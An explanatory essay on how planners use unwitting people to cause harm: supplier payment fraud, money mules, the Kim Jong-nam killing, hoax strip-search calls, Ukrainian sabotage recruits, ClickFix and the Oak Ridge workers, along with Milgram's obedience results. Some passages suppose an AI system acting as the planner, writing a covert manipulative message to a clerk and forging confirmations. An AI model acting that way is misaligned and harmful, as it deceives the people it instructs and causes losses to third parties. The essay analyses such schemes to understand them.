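# How people can be led to cause harm through instructions that look harmless

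## What does it mean to use a person who does not know the purpose?

An unwitting executor is a person who carries out an instruction without knowing the harm it serves. The instruction is usually an ordinary one, such as to pay a bill, forward a parcel or correct an entry in a file. Another person, the planner, gives the instruction to bring about the harm. The victim, who suffers the loss or injury, may never deal with either of them. Fraud investigators see this pattern with "money mules", people who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, often believing they are doing a job or a favour. Criminal lawyers call this pattern innocent agency.

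The planner may be one person, a group or an AI system. The roles can also overlap. A money mule who believed the job was legitimate may still face prosecution and lose access to banking, and so be both an executor and a victim.

An unwitting executor knows that she is moving money or changing an entry, but not what outcome the act will lead to. Her ignorance can be partial, and it can fade over time. *Money Mules*, from the FBI's office for reports of online crime, the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), sorts mules by what they know. Unwitting mules believe that they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Witting mules ignore warning signs, and some keep opening accounts after bank staff have cautioned them. Complicit mules know their part and may recruit others. Witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, so "unwitting" describes a person at a particular moment, and the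 same person could later make the same transfer while ignoring signs that something is wrong.

### How the outcome stays out of sight

A planner has roughly three ways to hide the outcome from the executor, and most schemes combine them. The first is a cover story, which gives the executor a false explanation of what the task is for. The second is task splitting, which divides a harmful plan into parts that each look harmless and gives them to different people, or to one person at different times. Task splitting can work without any lies, since each person may have a full and true description of their own part and still be unable to work out the whole plan. The third is distance in space, in time or along a chain of command, so that the effect appears somewhere else, weeks later, or in front of someone who doesn't know who acted.

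In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Krook (2026) takes as his model the heist film, where sometimes only the mastermind knows the whole plan and the rest of the team learn just what they need to know. He gives the hypothetical example of a planned attack split into five legal errands, each a purchase, booking or enquiry. A person given one errand would have nothing to report. The example depends on nobody having more than one errand, because someone with all five might well become suspicious.

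One phone call would reveal many hidden purposes, but people don't make it because they trust the apparent source of the instruction. In the frauds described in the FBI's *Business email compromise*, the message "appears to come from a known source making a legitimate request". IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam* describes how planners create that appearance. They study a firm before writing to it, identify who handles transfers and under what procedure, and then ask for money by whatever method the firm normally uses.

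Whether a scheme works depends on how much people trust the request, as well as on how well its purpose is hidden. Employees may go along with even a clumsy scheme if the request seems to come from their boss and they don't like to bother the boss with questions. A clerk who checks every change by habit can stop a scheme that was carefully hidden.

### A payment fraud with three employees

The commonest business version makes a good worked example. In what IC3 calls the "Supplier Swindle", a firm with a long-standing supplier receives a request to pay an invoice into a different account, which the fraudster controls. IC3 also saw a more ambitious variant in 2016: instead of diverting one payment, the perpetrators changed the remittance details, so that every later payment went to them. Suppose that this happens in a firm where three employees share the work of paying suppliers. (The three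 employees are an illustration; the method is real.)

The records clerk receives a message that seems to come from the supplier, saying that it has changed banks and giving the new account number. The clerk updates the supplier's file. Some weeks later, the real supplier sends a genuine invoice for goods it delivered. The approving manager compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, finds that they agree, and approves it. At the end of the week, the payments officer checks the account number on each approved invoice against the supplier file and releases the money.

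| Person | What they do | What they see | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | Changes the supplier's bank details | A routine notice from a known supplier | That the new account belongs to the planner |
| Approving manager | Approves an invoice | A correct invoice for goods received | That the bank details changed, and who asked for the change |
| Payments officer | Releases the payment | An approved invoice and an account number that matches the file | That the file itself is wrong |
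| Planner | Sends one message | The false account, the firm's routine and the payment to come | Nothing that matters to the scheme |

Only the clerk hears a lie. The manager handles a genuine invoice, so checking it more carefully wouldn't reveal the fraud. The payments officer does carry out a check meant to catch wrong payments, but he checks against a file that the clerk has already altered, so he confirms a wrong payment.

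All three forms of concealment are present, but the planner had to supply only the cover story, which is the change of bank. The firm itself split the tasks, because separating these jobs makes it harder for one dishonest employee to pay himself. Distance comes from the weeks between the update and the payment, and from the missing money first showing up in the supplier's books. In a related scheme that IC3 describes, the firm may hear nothing until a vendor follows up on an invoice.

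The chain often continues outside the firm. IC3 links these frauds to romance, lottery, employment and rental scams, whose victims may become unwitting mules who receive the diverted funds in their personal accounts and quickly send them on, usually abroad. Such a mule would be the fourth person to carry out part of the fraud unknowingly, and has probably never heard of the firm or the supplier.

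IC3 counted 40,203 incidents worldwide between October 2013 and December 2016, with about $5.3 billion in what it calls exposed losses. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) gives a headline total of $55 billion through December 2023. For 2025 alone, IC3 lists losses of $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. Losses on this scale are hard to attribute to a few careless clerks, though the figures cover every form of the scam, including fake requests from executives and lawyers, and not just the supplier version.

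### Persuasion, coercion and knowing obedience

Persuasion changes what somebody believes or wants. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a definition on which persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity for conscious deliberation, while coercion restricts the person's acceptable alternatives. The planner neither persuaded nor coerced the clerk in these senses. She wanted accurate supplier records both before and after the message came, nobody threatened her, and she was free to refuse. The planner did not change her aims, but gave her a false fact to act on.

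Knowing obedience is a separate case, in which the executor sees the harm, or enough of it, and acts because a person with authority has given the order. If a director told the payments officer to send the supplier's money to the director's cousin, and the officer did it, he would be obeying knowingly. He would type the same things as in the fraud, but he would see the harm and so could refuse to take part in it.

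These categories describe what moves a person at each step, so a long scheme may involve several of them. In IC3's account, impostors who pose as lawyers press their targets to act quickly or in secret, which adds pressure to a cover story. IC3 also warns that mules who try to stop may receive threats of violence against themselves or their families. A mule who at first did not know the purpose is then acting under coercion.

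### Manipulation, and whether a machine can intend it

The usual word for what the planner does to the clerk is manipulation. There is no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, drew four components out of earlier work:

- **Incentives.** Influencing the person pays. For an AI system, an incentive exists if the behaviour would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
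- **Intent.** The influence belongs to a process of reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness.** The person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** Somebody ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Together, these give a strict working definition of manipulation as covert, harmful influence that the influencer has an incentive to exert and exerts as part of a plan. Carroll and colleagues don't require all four elements. They also place manipulation alongside persuasion, whereas *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers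 disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence.

The payment fraud shows that the definition needs adjusting in its treatment of harm and covertness. Carroll and colleagues discuss harm mainly to the person under influence, whereas here most of it falls on the firm or the supplier. Covertness is harder to adjust. On their account, a person who knows that someone is influencing her and meaningfully assents has been persuaded. The clerk knows that someone is asking her to change a record, and she agrees to do it, so by this account the planner may merely have persuaded her.

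Whether using such a person counts as manipulation depends on what has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised in 2026) distinguishes two views. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that the influence itself must be hidden. Radim Belohrad and, in a different form, Gregory Whitfield hold that it is enough for the influencer to conceal the real intention. The second view fits the clerk, who sees the request but not its purpose. The standard objection to this view is that nagging and peer pressure count as manipulation although everyone can see what the nagger wants. This seems a strong objection to a general definition, but it doesn't affect this case, because an unwitting executor by definition doesn't know the purpose.

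The same entry reports a test from Alan Strudler, who holds that it is sufficient for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The clerk's case meets this test, since she would not have touched the file had she known whose account it was. A complicit mule's case does not, because he would act anyway. The manager too would have stopped if he had known, but the planner never addressed him or changed his behaviour. He approved a correct invoice, as he does every week, and the planner changed only the effect of his approval. So the planner manipulates the clerk but only makes use of the manager. Advice about spotting manipulative messages would not have helped the manager, because he never received one.

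Suppose that an AI system wrote the message to the clerk. The hidden-intention view requires a real intention behind the false one, and whether such a system has intentions is disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) presents the argument that if beliefs are representations of how things are, and desires are representations of a state to be achieved, there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents that have both. It also records the critic's reply that this kind of talk may be a useful heuristic about what is really a mechanism. We can leave the question open by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this assumes nothing about the system's real nature.

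Others have tried to define intent in a way that an investigator could check. Carroll and colleagues report a basic definition by Henry Ashton, one of their co-authors, who drew on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. For the message to the clerk, an outsider could probably establish that the system could have written something else and could see whether the money arrived. Foresight and benefit are harder to establish because they depend on the system's model of the world and on what it is optimising, neither of which can be easily inspected in language models. Behaviour may be a better guide. If the clerk asked for confirmation and the system forged one, then found a way round the next obstacle too, its conduct would look planned.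 *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also offers a definition that researchers can test through behaviour, but acknowledges that no definition of intention is universally accepted.

Carroll and colleagues point out that if manipulation were defined without intent, a system that happened to send a covert, harmful message once, while trying out actions during training, would count as a manipulator. But requiring intent is also difficult, because nobody agrees on how to measure it. A weaker definition is probably enough to describe what happens to the executor, who reads the same words whatever is going on inside the system. Under this definition, a system is a planner if it selects instructions because they tend to bring about the outcome.

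### Conflict, and asking

Much of the best-known evidence on harmful instructions comes from people who, unlike the clerk, believed they were causing harm. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, volunteers followed an experimenter's orders to give what they thought were painful electric shocks. They could hear the apparent victim protest, and many showed acute strain. Milgram measured how far they went before they refused. The clerk has no such strain to overcome because nothing has given her a reason to object, so the refusal rates from these experiments can't be applied directly to her.

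Whether the clerk can avoid causing harm depends on whether she checks the request, and with whom. Replying to the message doesn't help if the planner is the one who answers, so IC3 advises firms to confirm transfer requests through a separate channel, and by telephone only on a number they already had. The manager is in a harder position because every document in front of him is in order and he has no obvious question to ask. The obedience experiments become relevant again once someone starts to suspect something is wrong, such as a money mule who has another transfer to make that afternoon after a warning from her bank.

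## In which real cases were people used without knowing it?

A money mule whose bank has warned her may still be unwitting, depending on how she understood the warning, which usually only she knows. In real cases, camera footage and bank records can establish what somebody did, but they are much weaker evidence of what that person believed at the time. In one murder trial, the judge relied partly on how two women hurried to a washroom to infer what they knew.

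### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, in a Kuala Lumpur airport terminal, two women put their hands on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. Prosecutors said they had smeared him with VX, a banned nerve agent. He died within two hours. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, have always said they were being paid to take part in a prank for a reality TV show, DW reports. According to the prosecution, four North Korean men whom the women knew by code names had recruited and trained them and supplied the poison. All four left the country the same morning.

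The job could have seemed plausible to both women. Aisyah's mother told the BBC journalists Pham and Henschke, in *The women accused of killing Kim Jong-nam*, that her daughter had gone to Malaysia to film a show in which people were surprised with a spray of perfume. Huong had already appeared in two comic videos for a Vietnamese YouTuber, who paid her about $13 for each. In court, her lawyers played footage from Hanoi's airport, recorded eleven days before the killing. It shows Huong running up to a Vietnamese government employee, seeming to touch his face, and walking away, according to BenarNews' *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*.

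Both sides cited rehearsals like this one as evidence. The police said the women had practised in shopping malls, and argued that this showed a calculated attack. But if the women's account is true, the rehearsals led them to believe the act was safe. After doing the same thing to strangers with no ill effect, they would have had less reason to ask what was on their hands this time.

The women could have noticed the substance itself and the instruction, which police say they received, to wash their hands afterwards. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that in August 2018 Judge Azmi Ariffin said the prank story had not persuaded him. He gave great weight to the washing. The women had hurried to separate washrooms, looking tense before they washed and relaxed afterwards, and he had no doubt that they were removing poison. This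 seems less conclusive than he made it, because someone who has just smeared a stranger's face for a hidden camera might also hurry off to wash and be nervous until it was over. It also counts a little in Huong's favour that she was still in Malaysia when police arrested her two days later, long after the four men had fled.

The judge was deciding only whether the women had a case to answer, and the trial never reached a verdict on the murder charge. In March 2019, prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, after high-level lobbying by the Indonesian government. Her discharge did not amount to an acquittal, so prosecutors could charge her again (Euronews, 2019), though they said they had no plans to. Three weeks later they also dropped the murder charge against Huong, and she pleaded guilty to voluntarily causing injury with a dangerous weapon. She was sentenced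 to three years and four months from the day of her arrest (Dawn, *Murder charge dropped against suspect in Kim brother's killing*). With the usual reduction for good behaviour, she left prison that May.

So no court decided what either woman knew. Huong's plea doesn't settle the question, because the murder charge carried the death penalty and she had strong reason to accept a lesser charge whether or not she was guilty. The lead police investigator agreed under cross-examination that the four North Korean planners should also be on trial. North Korea has denied ordering the killing.

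### The strip-search telephone calls

The women at the airport walked away before Kim died, but in a series of hoax calls to American fast-food restaurants, the people who followed the caller's instructions were in the room with the victim for hours.

Between 1994 and 2004, a man pretending to be a police officer telephoned restaurants and persuaded managers, employees and outsiders to strip-search people, and in some cases to sexually assault them. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. The fullest account of these calls is in *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (2009), a Kentucky Court of Appeals ruling in the lawsuit that followed one of them. The Louisville broadcaster WHAS11 reports calls to dozens of restaurants in as many as 30 states.

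On 9 April 2004, the caller reached Donna Summers, an assistant manager at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. He said he was investigating a theft and described a suspect. Summers thought the description resembled an eighteen-year-old employee, Louise Ogborn. On his instructions, Summers searched Ogborn in the office and took away her clothes. When Summers had to return to work, the caller had her bring in her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. Nix followed the caller's orders for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted Ogborn. The episode lasted more than three hours.

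Summers told ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006) that she "honestly thought he was a police officer". There were several signs that something was wrong. Ogborn objected throughout and asked for her clothes, and no police officer arrived. It's also hard to think of an ordinary reason for an officer to want a manager's fiancé to guard a suspect. Two other employees did notice. Jason Bradley, a cook, spoke to the caller for a few minutes, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work. He refused to take part but didn't raise the alarm, and the caller asked for somebody else. Much later, Thomas Simms, a maintenance man, also refused, and he told Summers what the caller had just asked him to do.

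Summers then rang her own manager, Lisa Siddons, whom the caller had claimed all along to have on another line. Siddons had been asleep. The call ended the hoax, and Summers could have made it at any point in the evening. It was in effect a call-back, since she checked the caller's story with someone she already knew, on a number he had not given her.

McDonald's and the court disagreed about whether the company had warned its staff. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, the company quotes a passage from its training manual that forbids such searches and tells staff to call the local police. The employees ABC News interviewed in Mount Washington did not recall seeing it. The Court of Appeals held that the evidence supported the conclusion that corporate management knew about the earlier calls and consciously decided not to train or warn restaurant staff. The judges added that, on the evidence,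 a proper warning would have prevented further successful calls.

Summers only partly fits the definition of an unwitting executor. She knew she was strip-searching an employee and could see that the employee was distressed, but she didn't know that there was no investigation or, until later, that Nix had assaulted Ogborn. Her case is therefore close to knowing obedience, except that the authority she obeyed was false. Nix had even less claim to ignorance, whatever he believed about the man giving the orders, because he carried out the assault himself.

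The legal outcomes roughly followed this gradation. Nix pleaded guilty and received five years in prison. Summers lost her job and got probation for a misdemeanour, after a plea in which she accepted that the evidence was enough to convict her but did not admit guilt. A civil jury awarded Ogborn about $6.1 million. It also treated Summers, who had carried out the search, as a victim, awarding her $1.1 million against McDonald's for emotional distress. The appeal court upheld Ogborn's award and reduced Summers'. A jury acquitted David Stewart, the Florida man whom prosecutors accused of making the call, and in 2009 the court still referred to the caller as unknown.

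### Recruits for sabotage in Ukraine

More recent cases come mainly from Ukraine, whose security service, the SBU, accuses Russian intelligence of hiring Ukrainians over the messaging service Telegram to attack their own country. Between spring 2024 and mid-2025, the SBU arrested more than 700 people for espionage, arson or planning explosions, 175 of them under 18. The New Times' *FT* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report, gives these figures and adds that most of those arrested had acted knowingly. Press coverage tends not to distinguish them from the people who were used without knowing it.

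A seventeen-year-old whose story the Saudi Gazette reprinted from the BBC clearly knew what he was doing. He says that a handler promised him $2,000 to plant a bomb in a military van, and that he thought he might die while connecting it. The SBU stopped the attack, and he was awaiting trial when he spoke to the BBC. If the accusations are right, a teenager whom the SBU detained in Kremenchuk in April 2026 also knew what he was doing. The Kyiv Independent's *Teen recruited by Russia caught while preparing terror attack in Ukraine* (2026) reports that he was caught planting explosives near a police station.

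New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* describes a 42-year-old mother whose contact on Telegram told her to deliver a large sum of money. She was unknowingly carrying a bomb, and the explosion killed soldiers from Ukraine's demining corps. The magazine calls it a "suicide bombing", though she had never agreed to one. She had left her infant in a hostel nearby, which suggests that she expected to be back soon. She might have wondered why a stranger would trust her with so much cash, but someone who badly needs the fee may not want to look into that closely.

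A group of teenagers aged 14 to 17 had built the device on instructions from their own handlers and passed it to a woman who thought she was running an errand. The planner had split the work between her and the teenagers, who knew they were making a weapon. The teenagers could have told her the truth, but neither side had a reason to discuss what was in the package.

Others knew about the attack but not their full role in it. In March 2025, two boys aged 15 and 17 took a bomb to the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk. It exploded early in the bag one of them was carrying. The Irish Times' *Russia grooms Ukrainian teens as spies, saboteurs and unwitting suicide bombers* (2025) reports the allegation that their handlers set it off remotely. If so, the boys were willing to commit a bombing but did not know they were meant to die in it.

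What recruits know can also change during their recruitment. Prosecutors told DW's *The enemy within* (2025) that the tasks escalate, starting with something as minor as graffiti. One sixteen-year-old from Kharkiv ended up setting fires near railways. A boy who takes the first job may think of it as vandalism for pocket money, and by the time the purpose is clear, he has already broken the law for the recruiter. Andriy Nebytov, deputy head of Ukraine's National Police, said in the BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* that children "do not always fully realise the consequences of their actions". Unlike the courier, these children know what they are doing, but not how serious it is. *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage* raises the question of whether they are victims of a war crime, even though Ukrainian law holds them responsible.

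Recruiters also reach people in the European Union. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU exposes russia's agent in Europe who helped organize terrorist attacks*, a sixteen-year-old who had left Kharkiv for the EU in 2024 was looking for easy money on Telegram when Russian intelligence recruited him there. He then looked for people in Ukraine, mostly other teenagers, to carry out attacks, until the Polish authorities sent him back.

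Most of this information comes from the security service of a country at war, often before any trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that this country and Russia accuse each other of manipulating vulnerable people, including children and the elderly, into violence for quick pay.

### Money mules and computer users

Money mules are far more numerous. They often earn a commission, and the typical cover story is a job or a romance. OCCRP's *81 arrested across Europe in money mule schemes* lists the usual targets as newcomers to a country, students, the unemployed and people short of money, whom recruiters reach through job advertisements that look legitimate. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* adds that investigators in one EU country found criminals using refugees from the war in Ukraine as unwitting accomplices.

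The main warning sign is the job itself, because a real company has its own bank account and seldom needs to pay a stranger to lend it one. But someone who has just arrived in a country and doesn't know how its employers pay people may not find the arrangement strange.

Between June and November 2023, police in 26 countries ran a joint operation against money muling. They identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and made 1,013 arrests, according to the Spanish Banking Association's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023). There were about 23 mules for every recruiter, and roughly one arrest for every eleven people identified. The totals don't separate mules by what they knew, and police may have had many other reasons not to arrest someone, or not to have done so yet, so the low share of arrests doesn't show that most of the mules were innocent.

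In another common scheme, which security companies call ClickFix, the executor damages her own computer. A web page or message shows her a supposed error or security check and tells her to "fix" it by copying and running a command, which lets the attacker in. Prest (2026), in *Copy, Paste, Compromise*, points out that the attacker gets the user to start the process herself instead of delivering malicious software directly. This makes the attack harder to block, because security software built to catch dangerous links and attachments registers it as an authorised user running a command on her own machine.

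SC Media, reporting on Microsoft's annual threat review (2025), says that intruders first got access through ClickFix in 47% of the attacks Microsoft counted, and through ordinary phishing in 35%. These figures don't measure how many people saw a ClickFix page and closed it. VPNCentral's *Microsoft warns CAPTCHA and ClickFix tactics are driving credential theft campaigns* reports that attackers were still using the technique in the first quarter of 2026, alongside fake versions of CAPTCHAs (the tests websites use to check that a visitor is human). The email campaigns in that period aimed mainly to steal login details.

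A user could notice that websites don't ordinarily need visitors to run commands on their own computers. This is obvious to a programmer, but many other people have always dealt with computer problems by typing in something they don't understand because someone who does told them to. A genuine support desk may recently have asked them to do much the same.

### Oak Ridge

Somebody told a lie in all these cases, but at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the United States government mostly just withheld information from thousands of people, who didn't know what they were making.

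From 1944, about 10,000 young women operated the machines at the Y-12 plant that separated uranium-235 from uranium-238. The uranium-235 went into the bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, administrators gave the women no clue to what they were working on. They sat for hours in front of meters and dials and kept the readings level. Ruth Huddleston, an operator, recalled in the Tennessee Encyclopedia that she had no idea what they were doing and that they weren't allowed to talk to anybody about it.

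The women did not know the purpose of their work, yet the U.S. Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018) reports that they outperformed a group of scientists at it in a contest. So not knowing a task's purpose need not make someone worse at it, and a supervisor who looks only at the quality of the work has no practical reason to explain the purpose.

The Oak Ridge women knew that the purpose of their work was being kept from them, and had agreed to work on those terms. The blog Amusing Planet's *The Calutron Girls Who Helped Built The Atomic Bomb* (2022) quotes a manager who told the operators that he could train them but "cannot tell you what you are doing", and that God should have mercy on them if the enemy got there first. The control room had strong magnetic fields, and a billboard urged workers to keep quiet. Anyone could have concluded that the plant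 was making something important for the war, probably a weapon, and still not have guessed that it was an atomic bomb. The records clerk in the payment fraud had no such warning, and thought she knew what the change of bank details was for.

Whether these workers were used to cause harm depends on one's view of the bombing, and Huddleston herself was divided. She learned of the plant's part the day after the bombing, according to the U.S. National Archives. She felt that she had helped to end the war, "but I kept thinking I had a part in killing those people". Others learned much later. Smith, the plant's historian, recalls that when Gladys Owens returned to Oak Ridge in 2004, she told him she had never known what she was doing and asked him to show her.

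### Cover story, task splitting and distance

The cases combine the ways of hiding an outcome quite differently:

| Case | Cover story | Task splitting | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-nam | A television prank | Some: the men obtained the poison, the women applied it | Slight: the women left before he died |
| Strip-search calls | A police investigation | Some: the caller moved from one helper to the next | None for the people in the room |
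| Ukrainian courier | A delivery of cash | Yes: teenagers built the bomb, she carried it | None: the bomb was in her hands |
| Money mules | A job or a favour | Yes: each account holder moves the money one step | Large: the people who lost it are elsewhere |
| ClickFix | A repair or security check | Little | Some: the intrusion happens out of sight |
| Oak Ridge | None as such: "help end the war" was true | Extensive | Large: months, and an ocean |

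The cover story can be thin when the executor is far from the harm. A mule needs only a reason for moving money, because she never meets the person it came from. Oak Ridge, where the work was split the most and the harm was farthest away, needed no false explanation. When the executor is close to the victim, the story has to explain what she sees as well as what she does. The Kentucky caller's story had to account for a crying employee, and a criminal investigation does that better than most pretexts because people expect suspects to protest. These six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a representative sample.

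The known cases are only the ones that somebody uncovered. A bomb or a death at an airport leads to an investigation, but an altered record does not if nobody compares it with the original. The person who was used may also never find out, and then she cannot report it. If Owens could go almost sixty years without understanding her work at one of the most famous factories of the war, a clerk who changed one account number in 2016 may well have forgotten doing it. The known cases are therefore probably more violent than the unknown ones, and more of them probably failed.

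Executors also have good reason to claim ignorance. Aisyah and Huong faced the death penalty, and Nix told a court that he had felt as though the caller controlled his mind. Officials have their own interests too. Malaysian police and prosecutors had an interest in saying the women knew, while the Indonesian government had an interest in saying Aisyah did not. The Oak Ridge women's recollections are easier to believe because they did not risk prosecution, although they may misremember what they knew sixty years earlier. In the other cases, the better evidence is conduct that would make little sense if the person had known, such as the courier leaving her child in a hostel.

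The records also leave out most of the people who refused. The Kentucky court counted the McDonald's restaurants where the caller succeeded, so its total excludes restaurants where the manager hung up on him. As a result, nobody can tell from these cases how often such instructions work.

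## Do people obey more readily when they are removed from the harm?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can count refusals, which court files and news reports mostly leave out. They can also change one feature of a situation at a time, such as whether a person giving electric shocks can see who receives them. On the whole, people in these experiments obeyed harmful orders more readily when someone else performed the final act, and less readily when the victim was in the room. But they also obeyed less readily when the person giving the orders was far away, so the effect of distance depends on whether it separates people from the victim or from the person giving the orders.

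Most participants knew, or were supposed to believe, that they were hurting somebody, so the results are only indirect evidence about people who cause harm unknowingly. They show how much a person's refusal depends on some sign of the victim.

### Milgram's procedure

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes the version of his obedience experiment that made him famous. He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns for a supposed study of memory at Yale, and paid them $4.50 each for turning up. Each man met a stern experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as a second volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw always made the real participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". They went into the next room, where the learner was strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist.

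The teacher read out pairs of words and then tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock, announcing the voltage first and moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner received no shocks, but the teacher got a real 45-volt shock beforehand to convince him that the machine worked.

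If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. Teachers counted as obedient only if they went to 450 volts, and 26 of the 40 did. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted that between 0 and 3 percent would go that far.

### Distance from the victim

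Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the number of obedient participants in each against the handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. These are the versions that bear most directly on distance:

| Version | The participant's situation | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voice | The learner is in the next room and doesn't cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
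| Voice | The learner is in the next room and cries out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room | The learner sits close by | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Touch | The participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Another person gives the shocks | The participant only reads out the word pairs | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Friend or relative | The learner is someone the participant knows | 3 of 20 | 15% |
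| Experimenter leaves | He tells the participant to carry on and leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Recorded orders | The experimenter leaves, and recorded instructions take his place | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |

The largest effect of distance appears when somebody else presses the switch. In that version, 37 of 40 people obeyed (92.5%), compared with 25 of 40 (62.5%) in the voice version. The odds of obeying, which are the number who obeyed divided by the number who did not, were about 12 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, giving an odds ratio of about 7.4. This ratio is imprecise because only three people refused when somebody else pressed the switch, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28.

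Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 of the versions together, leaving out two in which going on to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to the end. Eight of 14 features made a difference in a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of obeying when the others stay the same. The odds of obeying were about nine times as high when another person gave the shocks (a coefficient of 2.22). Participants obeyed less when they were physically close to the learner, and also when the two were friends or relatives.

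The comparison is complicated, though, because the participant who only read out the words worked alongside supposed fellow volunteers, one of whom gave every shock without refusing. Compliant companions may encourage people to go on, even when they have to press the switch themselves. In a version where two such companions urged the participant to obey and he gave the shocks himself, 29 of 40 went to the end. Compared with that version, the odds ratio falls from 7.4 to about 4.7. The regression can't separate the effect of having compliant companions from the effect of not pressing the switch, because only one version had another person at the switch. Companions probably explain some but not all of the difference.

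The other comparisons also rest on small groups. Milgram ran one version twice with the same script but different actors, and 26 of 40 people obeyed the first cast but only 20 of 40 the second. The drop from 25 to 16 when the learner moved into the same room is not much larger than that difference. It is more convincing because obedience fell again when the participant had to touch the learner, and because the effect of closeness held up in the regression.

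The first two rows of the table show that hearing the victim's cries made almost no difference to how many people obeyed. If people obey because they don't perceive the victim's suffering, the cries should have made many more of them stop. But participants in the quieter version also heard signs of distress. Milgram explains that the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, and stopped answering after the first pounding. All 14 refusals came after that first pounding, with five men stopping at 300 volts, four more after the next shock, and the last five between 330 and 375. Comparing the two versions therefore tests one kind of sign against another, and groups of 40 are too small to rule out a moderate difference between them.

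Milgram also ran a pilot in which the learner did not react to the shocks at all. Scientific American reports that almost every teacher went to 450 volts, and Macmillan's *Table 9.3 Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* puts the figure at 100%. These are second-hand figures for a trial run, so they deserve less weight than the counts from the archive. But they fit the timing of the refusals, and together the figures and the timing suggest that people need some sign from the victim before they will stop, though a thump on the wall may be nearly as effective as a scream.

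The records clerk's situation in the payment fraud is closer to the pilot study than to any version in the table, because she hears nothing from the supplier who will lose the money. She also has fewer signs of harm than the pilot's participants, who could see a row of switches with the word "Danger" at one end.

### Distance from the person giving the orders

Obedience fell when the experimenter was not there. Of 40 participants, 9 went to the end after he left them to carry on alone, and 15 of 40 did so when he left recorded instructions. In the regression, the odds of obeying were about a third as high when he was absent. So distance from the authority reduced obedience, while distance from the victim increased it.

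Haslam and colleagues found that explicit orders were the strongest influence of all, and that few textbooks mention this. When participants could choose the shock level, one of 40 went to 450 volts. When a group of three chose it together and the other two kept asking for more, seven of 40 did. Most people did not want to give severe shocks, and did so only while someone with authority kept telling them to.

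A planner who works by email or telephone can still apply pressure, and an executor who sees no reason to stop doesn't need any. The Kentucky caller kept up the pressure by telephone for hours, and in a hospital study by Charles Hofling, nurses were ready to give an excessive dose on the telephoned order of a doctor they didn't know. Milgram's recorded instructions produced somewhat more obedience than no instructions, but the difference was six people, the same as the difference between the two casts of actors.

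### Did the participants believe in the shocks?

All of this depends on the participants believing that they were hurting someone. Milgram wrote that, with few exceptions, they did. When they were asked afterwards how painful the last shocks had been for the learner, their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was worded as if the shocks were real.

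Gina Perry, a co-author of *Meta-Milgram*, came to doubt Milgram's account after going through his archive. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) cites her finding that many participants suspected the shocks were not real, and notes that the standard story largely leaves this out. Haslam and colleagues add that Milgram's own notes suggest participants found some versions of the experiment hard to take seriously. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted replies, so some participants counted as obedient may have given in to more argument than the published procedure allows.

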